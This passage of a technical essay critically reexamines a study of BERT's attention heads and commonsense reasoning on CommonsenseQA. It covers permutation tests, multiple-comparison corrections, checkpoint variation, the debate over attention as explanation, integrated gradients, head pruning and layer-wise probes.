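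For head 9-0, the correction would probably be small. If only head 9-0 and layer 0's best head had a realistic chance of scoring highest, choosing between them on the test questions would inflate the winner's score by less than one point. The correction matters more for small relations and weak layers. It doesn't remove the effect of positional habits, which raise a head's score equally on both sets.

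### A permutation test that keeps positional habits

A permutation test replaces the theoretical baseline with one computed from the model's own choices. It shuffles the labels many times and checks how often the shuffled data give a result as high as the real one. For attention heads, the steps could be:

1. For every question, candidate and head, save the position of the question word that the head returns. Also save the position of each question concept.
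2. Put questions with the same number of tokens into one group.
3. Within each group, shuffle the concept positions among the questions. All five candidates of a question get the same new position.
4. Recompute the accuracy of all 144 heads with the same shuffle, and record the highest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 *B* times.
6. Compare each head's real accuracy with the *B* recorded maxima.

By the formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the p-value of a head with real accuracy $T$ is

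$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}\left(T_{\max}^{(b)} \ge T\right)}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\max}^{(b)}$ is the highest accuracy in shuffle *b*. The added ones keep the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level for any *B*. They also limit how small the p-value can be, with a minimum of 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. Shuffling needs only the saved positions and no further run of BERT, so several thousand shuffles are affordable.

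In a small example, three questions of eight tokens have the concept at positions 5, 3 and 6, respectively. One head always returns position 5. It scores one hit with the real labels and one after any shuffle, so its p-value is 1. Another head returns positions 5, 3 and 6. It scores three hits, which only one of the six possible label orders produces, so its p-value is 1/6. Three questions are too few for significance, but the test still distinguishes the head that follows the concept from the one that always returns the same position.

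More generally, the shuffles give each head its own baseline. Let $f_L(k)$ be the share of cases of length $L$ in which the head returns position $k$, and $g_L(k)$ the share of questions of that length with the concept there. For one-token concepts, the average accuracy after shuffling is

$$\sum_{L} \frac{n_L}{n} \sum_{k} f_L(k)\, g_L(k)$$

where $n_L$ is the number of questions of length $L$ and $n$ the total. A head that favours the positions where concepts usually occur gets a high baseline, and one that favours the question mark gets a baseline near zero. Middle-layer heads could thus beat their own baselines even though their accuracies are below 10.53%.

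A few heads with high baselines could supply all the maxima and hide real effects in other heads. To prevent this, the researcher can subtract each head's mean accuracy across shuffles from its accuracy, then divide by its standard deviation across shuffles, before taking the maximum. Multi-token concepts have to move as a block, and only among questions of the same length. A question with a unique length never changes in a shuffle, so the researcher should drop it or merge neighbouring lengths.

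The procedure for layers is the same, except that it averages each layer's 12 heads and records the highest of the 12 layer averages.

This test doesn't control for word type. After a shuffle, the concept's new position may fall on "a" or "does", so a head that attends mostly to nouns will beat the shuffled data. To test for a commonsense link, the researcher should instead use the difference between linked and unlinked candidates from the previous section. The shuffle then reassigns the labels "linked" and "unlinked" among each question's five candidates. If two are unlinked, there are ten possible assignments. A head that returns the same word for all five candidates shows no difference under any assignment, so it can't pass the test.

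### Correcting for many heads and layers

Comparing each head with the maximum over all heads already corrects for the number of heads tested. If no head has a real effect, the probability that at least one gets a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%.

A study with a separate p-value for each head or layer needs another correction. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$. Holm's method is never stricter and gives the same protection against even one false positive. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the lowest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the expected share of false positives among the positive results. It uses the same order, finds the largest rank $k$ whose p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and counts all results up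 to that rank as positive.

The best heads of the 12 layers show the difference. Eleven have p-values that are practically zero against the uniform baseline. Layer 5's, after correction for its 12 heads and with one case per question, is about 0.02. At a threshold of 0.05:

- Bonferroni requires 0.05/12 = 0.004, so layer 5 fails.
- Holm accepts the eleven lowest first and then compares layer 5 with 0.05/1, so it passes.
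- Benjamini-Hochberg compares layer 5 with 12 × 0.05/12 = 0.05, so it passes.

At 0.01, layer 5 fails all three. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first survey of all 144 heads, where a few false positives do little harm. Holm or the maximum is better for a claim about one particular head. If the p-values come from permutations, Holm's method also needs more shuffles, at least 2,879 for 144 heads, because the lowest p-value must be at or below 0.05/144.

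At about the same time as the commonsense study, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) formally tested in *The heads hypothesis* whether single heads in BERT have roles such as attending to nearby tokens, to separators or to grammatically related words. Their score is a head's average attention to the relevant tokens divided by its average attention to all tokens. In the earlier "countryside" example, the invented head gave "bird" a weight of 0.16 in a sequence of 12 tokens, so its score would be 0.16 × 12 ≈ 1.9.

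Pande and colleagues treated each input sequence as one observation and tested whether a head's mean score exceeds a set threshold. They found that a few extreme sequences can inflate the average. One head averaged above 3, but the test could not confirm that its true mean was above 3. They tested each head at a significance level of 0.05, which, without a correction for multiple comparisons, allows about seven false positives among 144 heads for each role. Most of their p-values were close to 0 or 1, however, so a correction would probably change few results.

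Their threshold is also useful here because even a trivial lead over 10.53% can be statistically significant, and testing against a higher value requires a lead large enough to matter. If the threshold were 21%, the rough estimate for picking a content word at random, head 9-0 would still pass by a wide margin, but the best heads of layers 3 and 4, at 24.74% and 24.10%, would fail at the 0.01 level after correction for 12 heads.

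### Intervals and close rivals

Each accuracy should also have a confidence interval, because a p-value doesn't show how large an effect is or how precisely it was measured. With one case per question, the 95% interval is 43.9% to 49.7% for head 9-0 and 43.3% to 49.0% for the best head in layer 0, which has an accuracy of 46.16%. With 5,735 independent cases, the intervals would be less than half as wide.

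Both heads answered the same cases, so the right test of the gap between them uses only the cases where one head scored a hit and the other missed. Even if all 5,735 cases are independent, the gap of 38 hits is significant at the 0.05 level only if there are fewer than about 376 such cases, or 6.6% of the total. If the two heads' hits were unrelated, there would be about 2,850 such cases, and the gap would be far from significant.

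A bootstrap can measure this uncertainty. The researcher draws 1,147 questions at random from the original 1,147, with repeats allowed, finds the best head again, and does this many times. Head 9-0 would score higher than the competing head in layer 0 in about 62% of these resamples with one case per question, and in about 76% with five independent cases, if the two heads' hits are unrelated.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard applied this kind of check to circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They repeated the search for a circuit on 100 resamples of the data, for three tasks and three language models. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561, where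 1 would mean identical circuits.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report such figures. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The same measure works for lists of top heads. For example, two top-ten lists that share seven heads have an index of 7/13, or 0.54.

They also found that the choice of method could matter more than the choice of data. On one task, changing how the search combined and tested its scores produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.086. Head scoring involves similar choices, such as whether to sum the weights of a concept's tokens and whether to exclude punctuation. A careful study would repeat the analysis under each reasonable rule and report whether the same layers rank highest.

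### One checkpoint is a sample of one

Testing on more questions can make the accuracy estimates for one model very precise, but it can't show whether another BERT would have the same profile. Pretraining starts from random weights and presents the text in random order, so the same procedure could have produced many checkpoints (saved sets of weights) other than the released BERT-base. The five runs that Cui and colleagues report don't address this, because they repeat only the fine-tuning, from the same pretrained weights.

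In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made it possible to measure this variation by publishing 25 versions of BERT-base, trained with different random starting weights and different orders of the training text. Each version took about 4.5 days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 on most standard tasks, but it beat all of them on one paraphrase test and did worse than all of them on a reading test, perhaps partly because the training setup was not identical.

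Models that perform alike on one measure can differ greatly on another. Sellam and colleagues used each checkpoint to work out which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy was similar across checkpoints (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation between a model's gender bias and the actual gender split in each occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one checkpoint could have reported either almost no bias or a strong one.

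Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples checkpoints and test items at the same time. For head accuracy, let $h(s,i)$ be the score of checkpoint *s* on question *i*, for example the average over the heads of layer 10 and the five candidates. One bootstrap round draws 25 checkpoints $s^*$ and 1,147 questions $i^*$, both with repeats allowed, and computes

$$\hat{\theta}^* = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25} \frac{1}{1147}\sum_{k=1}^{1147} h(s^*_j, i^*_k)$$

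The spread of this value over 1,000 or more rounds gives the confidence interval. The share of rounds in which the value falls below the baseline is the p-value. With a single checkpoint, every round would draw the same one, so the method could not estimate variation between checkpoints. If the researchers also fine-tune each checkpoint several times, they first average the score over those runs.

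The test needs to resample both checkpoints and occupations. Sellam and colleagues compared two training methods meant to reduce the bias and found a difference of 0.064 in the correlation. Its p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the checkpoints, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. A study that ignored the limited number of occupations would have called the difference significant.

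Running the head analysis on all 25 checkpoints would mean processing about 143,000 short sequences, which takes little compute for a model of this size. But the results can't be compared head by head, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the layer's output unchanged, so the head that corresponds to 9-0 may have a different number in another checkpoint. The comparison should use either the average of each layer or its best head, with the best head chosen separately in each checkpoint on questions left out of the comparison.

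A claim about location is then easy to test. In the released raw model, for example, the average head does much better in layer 10 than in layer 5. If layer 10 were ahead in 20 of the 25 checkpoints, the probability of such a result under equal odds would be 0.002, and for 18 of 25 it would be 0.02.

Recent work on other models suggests that some parts of a profile will repeat better than others. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-type models up to 50 times each from different random starts. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and measured how closely their attention weights matched on 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the similarity was close to 1.0 in an early layer, fell to about 0.70 in a middle one, and rose again towards the top. Middle layers varied more in deeper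 models, and the matches were worse for longer prompts.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studied heads that attend to the previous token. In repeated training runs of a 14-million-parameter model, these heads appeared at nearly the same point in training, but they formed in one of two adjacent layers, depending on the run.

BERT reads in both directions and trains on a different task, so these results may not carry over exactly. They still make it risky to interpret a difference of one or two layers in a single checkpoint. If BERT's middle layers vary as much as those in Bali and colleagues' models, layer 0's high average is more likely to recur than the exact pattern in layers 3 to 8.

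## Checking whether the model uses the link to choose its answer

A head's attention can pick out the question concept without affecting BERT's answer. To look for an effect, Cui and colleagues measure a head's attention from each of a question's five candidate answers to the question concept. The candidate with the strongest link is the "most associated target" (MAT). The answer match is the share of questions for which the model chooses the MAT.

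Let $A_c$ be the tokens of candidate *c* and $C$ those of the question concept. The link of candidate *c* in head *n* of layer *m* is the average weight between them:

$$\ell_c^{m,n} = \frac{1}{|A_c|\,|C|}\sum_{j \in A_c}\sum_{i \in C}\alpha_{j,i}^{m,n}$$

With $\hat{c}_d$ for the model's choice on question *d*, the answer match is

$$\mathrm{match}^{m,n} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}\left(\arg\max_c\, \ell_c^{m,n} = \hat{c}_d\right)$$

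In an invented example, "bird" gets a weight of 0.16 from "countryside", 0.14 from "forest", 0.12 from "cage", 0.10 from "windowsill" and 0.05 from "desk". The head picks "countryside", the right answer, because its weight is highest, but the question is a match only if BERT also chooses "countryside". A head that picked one of the five candidates at random would match 20% of the time.

This measure avoids one weakness of head accuracy. A head that attends to "bird" only because it is the first noun does so for all five candidates, so the effect largely cancels out. But this measure is more sensitive to candidate length than head accuracy is. Each token's attention weights sum to 1 over the whole sequence, so a long candidate adds tokens that compete with "bird" for attention. If BERT also tends to choose short candidates, the match could exceed 20% for that reason alone.

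*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) shows how to control for length. The paper measured the share of attention that ten language models gave to a false claim in a question. This share was higher on questions the models got wrong, and the difference was significant for nine of the ten. It remained significant for the same nine in a regression that included the claim's length as a second variable. A similar regression for BERT would use a candidate's link and number of tokens to predict whether the model chooses it.

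At least three candidates per question have a ConceptNet link, so a head that linked just those three, all equally strongly, would match the right answer only a third of the time.

For comparison, Cui and colleagues repeat the test with the link from the answer concept to CLS. The classifier reads only the CLS vector, so one might expect this link to matter more.

### Results in the top layer

In layer 11 of the fine-tuned model, the answer match averages 45.87% over the 12 heads, ranging from 32.00% to 54.14%. The CLS link matches the choice in 18.85% of cases. In the frozen model, where only the output layer has been trained, the answer match averages 28.42% and the CLS match averages 10.76%. Cui and colleagues take this as strong evidence that BERT relies on commonsense cues, and that fine-tuning makes it use them more.

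However, the CLS link is a poor baseline. In the frozen model, the answer match is 8.4 points above chance and the CLS match is 9.2 points below it, so the CLS link is also related to the choice, but in the opposite direction. Chance is a better baseline, and the frozen model's 8.4-point margin over it is modest.

Head 11-2 is an exception to the CLS averages. After fine-tuning, its CLS link matches the choice in 56.23% of questions, more than the concept link does in any head of the layer. The CLS match also varied from 6.04% to 22.80% over five fine-tuning runs, while the answer match stayed between 41.88% and 45.91%.

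Cui and colleagues then count how many of the 12 heads favour the correct answer to each question. On the 158 questions where none do, the model is right 20.89% of the time. Its accuracy is 53.79% with three heads, 68.18% with six and 92.98% with nine, and it correctly answers all 36 questions where all 12 heads favour the correct answer. They conclude that using commonsense cues leads to better predictions.

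But the same trend would appear if the heads simply agreed with the model's choice, right or wrong. The published tables allow a check that the paper doesn't make. Multiplying the counts out gives the following, provided that both tables come from the same fine-tuning run:

| Questions in which the model is | Number | Average head favours the model's choice | Average head favours the right answer |
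|---|---|---|---|
| right | 672 | 48.5% | 48.5% (the same candidate) |
| wrong | 475 | 42.1% | 20.6% |

When the model is wrong, the top-layer heads favour its wrong choice about twice as often as the right answer. They match its choice almost as closely as when it is right. The rise from 20.89% to 100% thus results mostly from this agreement between the heads and the model's choice, and is not evidence that the links supply correct knowledge.

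On the questions the model gets wrong, the right answer does better than the other rejected candidates, which average 12.4% each. This could mean that the links hold some commonsense knowledge, or equally that the right answer is often the model's second choice.

### Results by layer

Cui and colleagues also report the answer match for other layers, measured in two ways. They compare each layer's links with the final answer of the full fine-tuned model. In a separate experiment, they attach a classifier to each layer in turn and compare that layer's links with the answers of the resulting shortened model. The figures below are percentages, and those for the full model are means of five runs.

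| Layer | Full fine-tuned model, average head | Fine-tuned, classifier on this layer: average head | Best head | Frozen, classifier on this layer: average head | Best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 44.11 | 45.87 | 54.14 | 28.42 | 36.88 |
| 10 | 25.24 | 26.65 | 46.56 | 27.11 | 37.66 |
| 9 | 22.27 | 27.86 | 37.40 | 28.50 | 39.84 |
| 8 | 20.29 | 24.01 | 34.61 | 24.76 | 30.08 |
| 7 | 20.11 | 21.39 | 31.82 | 21.53 | 25.81 |
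| 6 | 19.08 | 24.40 | 31.73 | 24.04 | 37.05 |
| 5 | 20.08 | 23.64 | 31.56 | 24.02 | 31.21 |
| 4 | 19.66 | 25.01 | 34.44 | 24.03 | 33.39 |
| 3 | 22.03 | 34.13 | 44.73 | 27.67 | 41.06 |
| 2 | 19.95 | 32.48 | 44.20 | 21.02 | 25.81 |
| 1 | 19.34 | 19.47 | 23.71 | 20.74 | 23.63 |
| 0 | 20.32 | 19.50 | 23.45 | 18.81 | 20.58 |

In the full model, the match stays close to 20% from layer 0 to layer 8, with a small bump in layer 3. It rises to 22.3% in layer 9 and 25.2% in layer 10, then jumps to 44.1% in layer 11. Head accuracy follows a very different pattern across layers. Layer 0 has some of the heads that find the question concept most often, but its links are unrelated to the model's choice, perhaps because those heads attend to the concept whatever the candidate is.

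By this measure, the layer with the frozen model's best head again does not have the highest average. The best head, at 41.06%, is in layer 3, but layers 9 and 11 have slightly higher averages.

### Agreement without use

The jump occurs in layer 11, where the link can't affect the answer because the classifier uses only the final CLS vector, not the final vectors of the answer's tokens. Deleting every such link in that layer wouldn't change BERT's answers.

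The same is true of the shortened models. When the classifier sits on layer 3, for example, that layer is the last one, so its links from answer to question can no longer affect the CLS vector that the classifier reads. So none of the figures in the last four columns of the table can show that a model used the link. Only the full model's links in layers 0 to 10 could have influenced its answers, and the average match in those layers is at most 25.2%.

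The high match in the top layer must have another cause. Both the attention weights and the answer score are computed from the output vectors of layer 10, and the lower layers may already have determined which candidate fits the question. Suppose they produce a large value in one component of every token's vector when the candidate fits. The classifier can use this value from the CLS vector, and the same value can strengthen the attention from "countryside" to "bird". The link and the score would then rise together without either influencing the other.

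This could also explain why fine-tuning raises the match. A head uses the same query and key matrices for every token. Fine-tuning adjusts these matrices in layer 11 only through the attention from CLS, but the adjusted matrices also change the attention from the answer's tokens. If CLS learns to attend to the question concept when a candidate fits, the answer's tokens may start to do so too.

BERT may still use the links in the lower layers, even though the match there is near 20%, because an average over 12 heads can hide one or two that matter. Cui and colleagues also chart the best head of each layer, and report that fine-tuning tends to weaken its match in the lower layers and strengthen it in the higher ones, especially the top layer. The model might also combine several weak links, including links to words other than the question concept. To find out whether BERT uses the links, a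 researcher has to measure how the answer depends on the weights or change the weights directly.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

When Cui and colleagues did this work, researchers already disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that the weights mostly don't. They tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, with a single layer of attention on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

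"Attention Is Not Explanation" tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance, and whether changing the weights changes the model's output. It found little support for either. One of the other measures was gradients, which show how much a small change in a word would change the output. On text classification, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means the same order. Very different weights could also give nearly the same output. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste". When the attention was moved to "was", the output was still 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006.

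The correlations were much higher, between 0.65 and 0.81, when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that treats each word separately. This difference matters for BERT because its vectors above layer 0, like the LSTM's, mix information from several words.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and reached a similar but milder conclusion. Higher weights tended to affect the model's output more, but the relationship was noisy, and gradients often predicted the effects better than the weights did.

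Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the experiments with alternative weights. A model computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had detached the weights and picked new ones for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that even if another set of weights gives the same output, the original set can still be *an* explanation, if not the only one.

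Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed better tests. One retrains the model with equal attention weight on every word. On a news task, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the task hardly needed attention and couldn't settle the dispute. On hospital notes about diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

In another test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. They then trained other models to match the LSTM's predictions while attending to different words. This was possible, which confirms part of the original criticism. But the simpler network performed poorly with these models' weights in three of four tasks, scoring 0.503 on diabetes. The LSTM's weights therefore seem to contain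 information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its output. A head that connects "countryside" with "bird" is plausible evidence of common sense, but claiming that BERT relies on this connection to answer is a claim about faithfulness and needs stronger evidence.

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out a further problem, which *Order in the Court* (2021) also mentions: raw weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. A head's output is a sum of weighted value vectors, so the contribution of token *j* to token *i* has the length

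$$\left\lVert \alpha_{i,j} v_j \right\rVert = \alpha_{i,j} \left\lVert v_j \right\rVert$$

If SEP gets a weight of 0.30 and has a value vector of length 1, it contributes 0.30. If "bird" gets a weight of only 0.16 but has a value vector of length 5, it contributes 0.80, so ranking the two by weight alone would wrongly put SEP first.

Researchers still disagree, now mostly about how much attention weights show on their own. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats them as a partial explanation, and tests this by removing the sentences that receive the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) describes methods that trace attention through successive layers, because those layers mix information from different tokens. It also describes later methods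 that combine attention with gradients. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), such combinations generally work better than attention alone.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and notes that most earlier work used encoder models for classification. It redirects 16% to 24% of the attention in models that generate text and checks whether their behaviour changes as predicted. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that attention patterns are useful for forming hypotheses, but that only an intervention can show whether a model depends on them.

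### Integrated gradients

Cui and colleagues cite the criticism by Kobayashi and colleagues as their reason for adding a second measure of link strength, the attribution score. It estimates how much each attention weight contributes to a candidate's score. They compute it with integrated gradients, in the same way as Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*:

1. Set all attention weights of one layer to zero, so that no token attends to any other. This is the baseline.
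2. Raise all the weights together towards their real values in 20 equal steps.
3. At each step, compute the gradient of the candidate's score with respect to each weight, which is how fast the score would change if that weight alone changed slightly.
4. Average the 20 gradients for each weight.
5. Multiply the average by the real weight.

With $F$ for the candidate's score and $\alpha$ for all the weights in the layer, the attribution score of one weight is

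$$\mathrm{Atr}(\alpha_{j,i}) \approx \alpha_{j,i} \cdot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial F\left(\frac{k}{20}\,\alpha\right)}{\partial \alpha_{j,i}}$$

A single gradient at the real weights could miss an important link. Suppose the candidate's score rises by 10 points per unit of weight until the weight reaches 0.1, and then stays flat. If the real weight is 0.2, the gradient there is zero, which would suggest that the link doesn't matter. Over the whole path from 0 to 0.2, the average gradient is about 5, so the attribution is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the amount the link added to the score. More generally, the attributions of all the weights in a layer add up to approximately the difference between the real score and the baseline score.

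One weakness of the method is that its gradients may not reflect how the model usually works. Real attention weights sum to 1 for each token, but on this path they sum to 0.05, 0.10 and so on, which never happens in normal use.

Hao and colleagues tested attribution on BERT-base with four classification tasks. SEP tokens had large attention weights but small attribution scores, which fits the earlier finding that attention to them has little effect. Removing only the two highest-attribution heads from each layer sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the heads with the highest average attention reduced it much less. This is good evidence that attribution is a better measure than attention weight of what affects the output.

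In the commonsense test, Cui and colleagues report an average answer match of 35.67% by attribution in layer 11 of the fine-tuned model, against 29.83% for the CLS link. They describe the trend as consistent with the attention results. The averages do differ in the same direction, but the CLS link has the higher match in four of the 12 heads. The two measures also rank the heads differently. Head 11-7 has the highest match by attention and one of the lowest by attribution (25.98%). Across the 12 heads, the correlation between match by attention and match by attribution is −0.54, calculated from the published table.

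These attribution figures have a more basic problem. Since a link from the answer to the question in layer 11 can't affect the score, its gradient is zero at every step:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_{j,i}^{11,n}} = 0 \quad \text{for every token } j \text{ other than CLS}$$

Its attribution must therefore also be zero for all five candidates, as must the attribution of the link from the answer to CLS. If the program broke these ties by always taking the same candidate, every head would have the same match, but the published figures range from 22.93% to 52.14%. Perhaps the scores came from a lower layer, or the program measured something other than what the paper describes. The paper's code might settle this, but until someone checks it, the top-layer attribution results are unexplained and can't support the claim that BERT uses the link. The method doesn't have this problem in layers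 0 to 10, where it would improve on raw attention.

### Removing heads

The study's only intervention is a pruning experiment. Cui and colleagues rank the heads in each layer by their answer match, measured by attribution, and remove them one by one by setting their output to zero. Accuracy on the development questions falls as they remove more heads, and it falls much faster if they start with the highest-match heads. They conclude that capturing commonsense features is crucial to the model's predictions.

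If removing certain heads lowers accuracy, the model was using them, which the correlations can't show. But removing a head deletes everything it does, not only its link between answer and question concept. In layer 11, for instance, any drop in accuracy can only come from losing what CLS attends to, because only the head's output at CLS reaches the classifier.

The ranking also favours heads that affect the output for any reason. An attribution score measures influence on a candidate's score, so a head whose attributions strongly support the chosen candidate will often rank high. Removing that head should hurt the model's performance even if the head has nothing to do with common sense. Cui and colleagues do not describe a comparison with random heads or with heads of similar importance.

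A matched control would deal with this. For each head with a high answer match, the researcher picks another head in the same layer with a low match but about the same overall importance. Hao and colleagues offer a suitable measure of importance for head *h*, the average of its largest attribution score over a set of examples *x*:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{i,j}\, \mathrm{Atr}_h(\alpha_{i,j})\right]$$

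The researcher then removes either the high-match heads or their partners and compares the drops in accuracy, repeating this for many choices of partners. If the drops are similar, the high-match heads mattered because they were important in general. As with head accuracy, the heads should be ranked on different questions from those used to measure the drops.

Kadem and Zheng list some general limits of such experiments. Setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state it never normally reaches, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Replacing the output with its average over the dataset reduces this problem. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both greatly reduces accuracy. Other heads may also compensate for a removed head. A small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a head.

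An even more direct test would leave the heads in place and remove only the link. In one of the layers from 0 to 10, the researcher sets the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the question concept to zero and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. For comparison, the researcher removes the same amount of attention from another content word in the question, such as "live". If BERT depends on the commonsense link, the first change should alter its choices more often than the second. Neither change should alter any answer when applied to layer 11, so the researcher can use that layer as a simple check of the code.

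## Checking the location with layer-by-layer probes and interventions

Head accuracy depends on only a small part of BERT. The query and key matrices, which set the attention weights, hold about a sixth of the parameters in each layer. The feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately after the heads, holds about two thirds. It could contain commonsense knowledge that barely affects the attention weights. Researchers can look for such knowledge by training probes on each layer's output vectors, or by changing parts of the network and measuring the effect on its predictions.

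### A classifier on each layer

Cui and colleagues attached a linear classifier to each layer's CLS vector in turn and trained it on CommonsenseQA. They did this once with BERT frozen and once with all the layers up to the classifier fine-tuned. The last column shows the difference between the two results.

| Layer | Frozen BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 39.23 | 58.59 | 19.4 |
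| 10 | 35.48 | 56.50 | 21.0 |
| 9 | 33.74 | 53.36 | 19.6 |
| 8 | 32.52 | 51.53 | 19.0 |
| 7 | 33.57 | 49.35 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 32.96 | 48.74 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 32.00 | 45.95 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 32.43 | 44.99 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 33.83 | 40.28 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 21.88 | 37.58 | 15.7 |
| 1 | 20.40 | 26.68 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 19.27 | 23.02 | 3.8 |

Cui and colleagues note that the frozen model is most accurate at the top and generally less accurate towards the bottom. They conclude that pretraining puts more of the relevant commonsense knowledge in the higher layers.

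In the frozen column, however, accuracy jumps at layer 3 instead of rising gradually. The comparisons below are calculated from the published table. With 1,147 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points near 20% and 1.4 points near 33%, so layers 0 to 2 are indistinguishable from chance (20%). Accuracy then rises by 12 points, or 137 questions, at layer 3 and stays between 32% and 34% up to layer 9. Layer 3 has the highest accuracy of these layers, only 21 questions above the lowest.

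Layer 10 gets only 20 more questions right than layer 9, which could also be chance, but layer 11 gets 63 more right than layer 9, which is probably a real difference. The data thus show a step at layer 3 and a smaller rise at the top, with no measurable change in between.

The rise at the top may reflect BERT's pretraining more than common sense. In pretraining, BERT used the top-layer CLS vector to predict whether the second segment followed the first, a task similar to judging whether a candidate fits a question. No other layer's CLS vector had a classifier attached.

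The software may have added to this advantage. Cui and colleagues used the Hugging Face library's version of BERT for multiple-choice questions, which normally passes the CLS vector through one more pretrained transformation, the pooler, before the classifier. Pretraining fitted the pooler to the output of layer 11. If Cui and colleagues kept it for every layer, the lower layers' vectors went through a transformation fitted to a different layer's output.

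The chance-level results for layers 0 to 2 also need caution. Cui and colleagues trained for three passes over the data with at least 16 questions per update, so there were at most about 1,800 updates. A linear classifier may need more if the useful differences between CLS vectors are small. Longer training would show whether these layers really contain nothing the classifier can use.

Chance may also be too low a baseline for the plateau, because a classifier could reach 33% partly by learning what correct answers tend to look like, regardless of the question. Training the same classifiers on the candidate answers alone would measure this, and a control task with random labels would show how much they can memorise.

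The fine-tuned column can't show which layers hold knowledge from pretraining, because each row trains more layers than the one before. Fine-tuning adjusts three layers when the classifier is on layer 2 and twelve when it is on layer 11. Cui and colleagues take the larger gains near the top as evidence that commonsense knowledge in the higher layers is more useful, but a deeper network would probably gain more from fine-tuning anyway.

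Still, fine-tuning raises accuracy at layer 2 from 21.88% to 37.58%, above the plateau reached with frozen layers. The bottom three layers can therefore support better answers than the results of a linear classifier on the frozen CLS vector suggest, although some of this ability may come from the training questions.

### The contrast with grammar

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen layers of BERT and other models for seventeen language tasks. The probes often did about as well as the best specialised systems, but they failed on some tasks that need fine-grained grammatical knowledge, such as finding the phrases that a conjunction joins. Cui and colleagues contrast their own result with this work, which they say places syntactic information more in BERT's lower layers.

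Besides testing different types of knowledge, the two studies read different vectors. Most of Liu and colleagues' tasks concern single words or pairs of words, and the probe reads the vectors of those words. The commonsense classifier reads only the CLS vector, which first has to collect information from the whole sequence. This delay could explain part of the apparent difference between grammar and common sense. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of vector for both, for example by reading commonsense information from the answer's own tokens.

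Probe results also depend on the difficulty of the task. *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code* (Da and Kasai, 2019) tested whether a simple classifier could tell from BERT-large's output if an attribute applies to an object. Each pair was turned into a sentence, such as "A shirt is made of cotton", and one classifier was trained per attribute. The median F1 score was 82.7, against 46.1 for GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. Adding information from the ConceptNet knowledge graph raised it to 90.7, so BERT's output lacked some of what the graph contains. Da and Kasai did not compare layers, but their result shows that a modest score on CommonsenseQA doesn't mean BERT has little commonsense information, because choosing among five plausible answers requires more than knowing an object's properties.

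### Storing, moving and reading out

The frozen classifiers and the heads show almost opposite patterns of accuracy across layers. Layer 0 has the highest average head accuracy in the raw model, but its classifier performs at chance. Layer 5 has the lowest average head accuracy, yet its classifier's accuracy is on the plateau.

These results are compatible if knowledge passes through several stages. A part of the network *stores* an association if its weights supply that association, for example by adding information about habitats to the vector for "bird". Attention *moves* information from one token to another. *Reading out* information means converting it into a form that the final classifier or word predictor can use.

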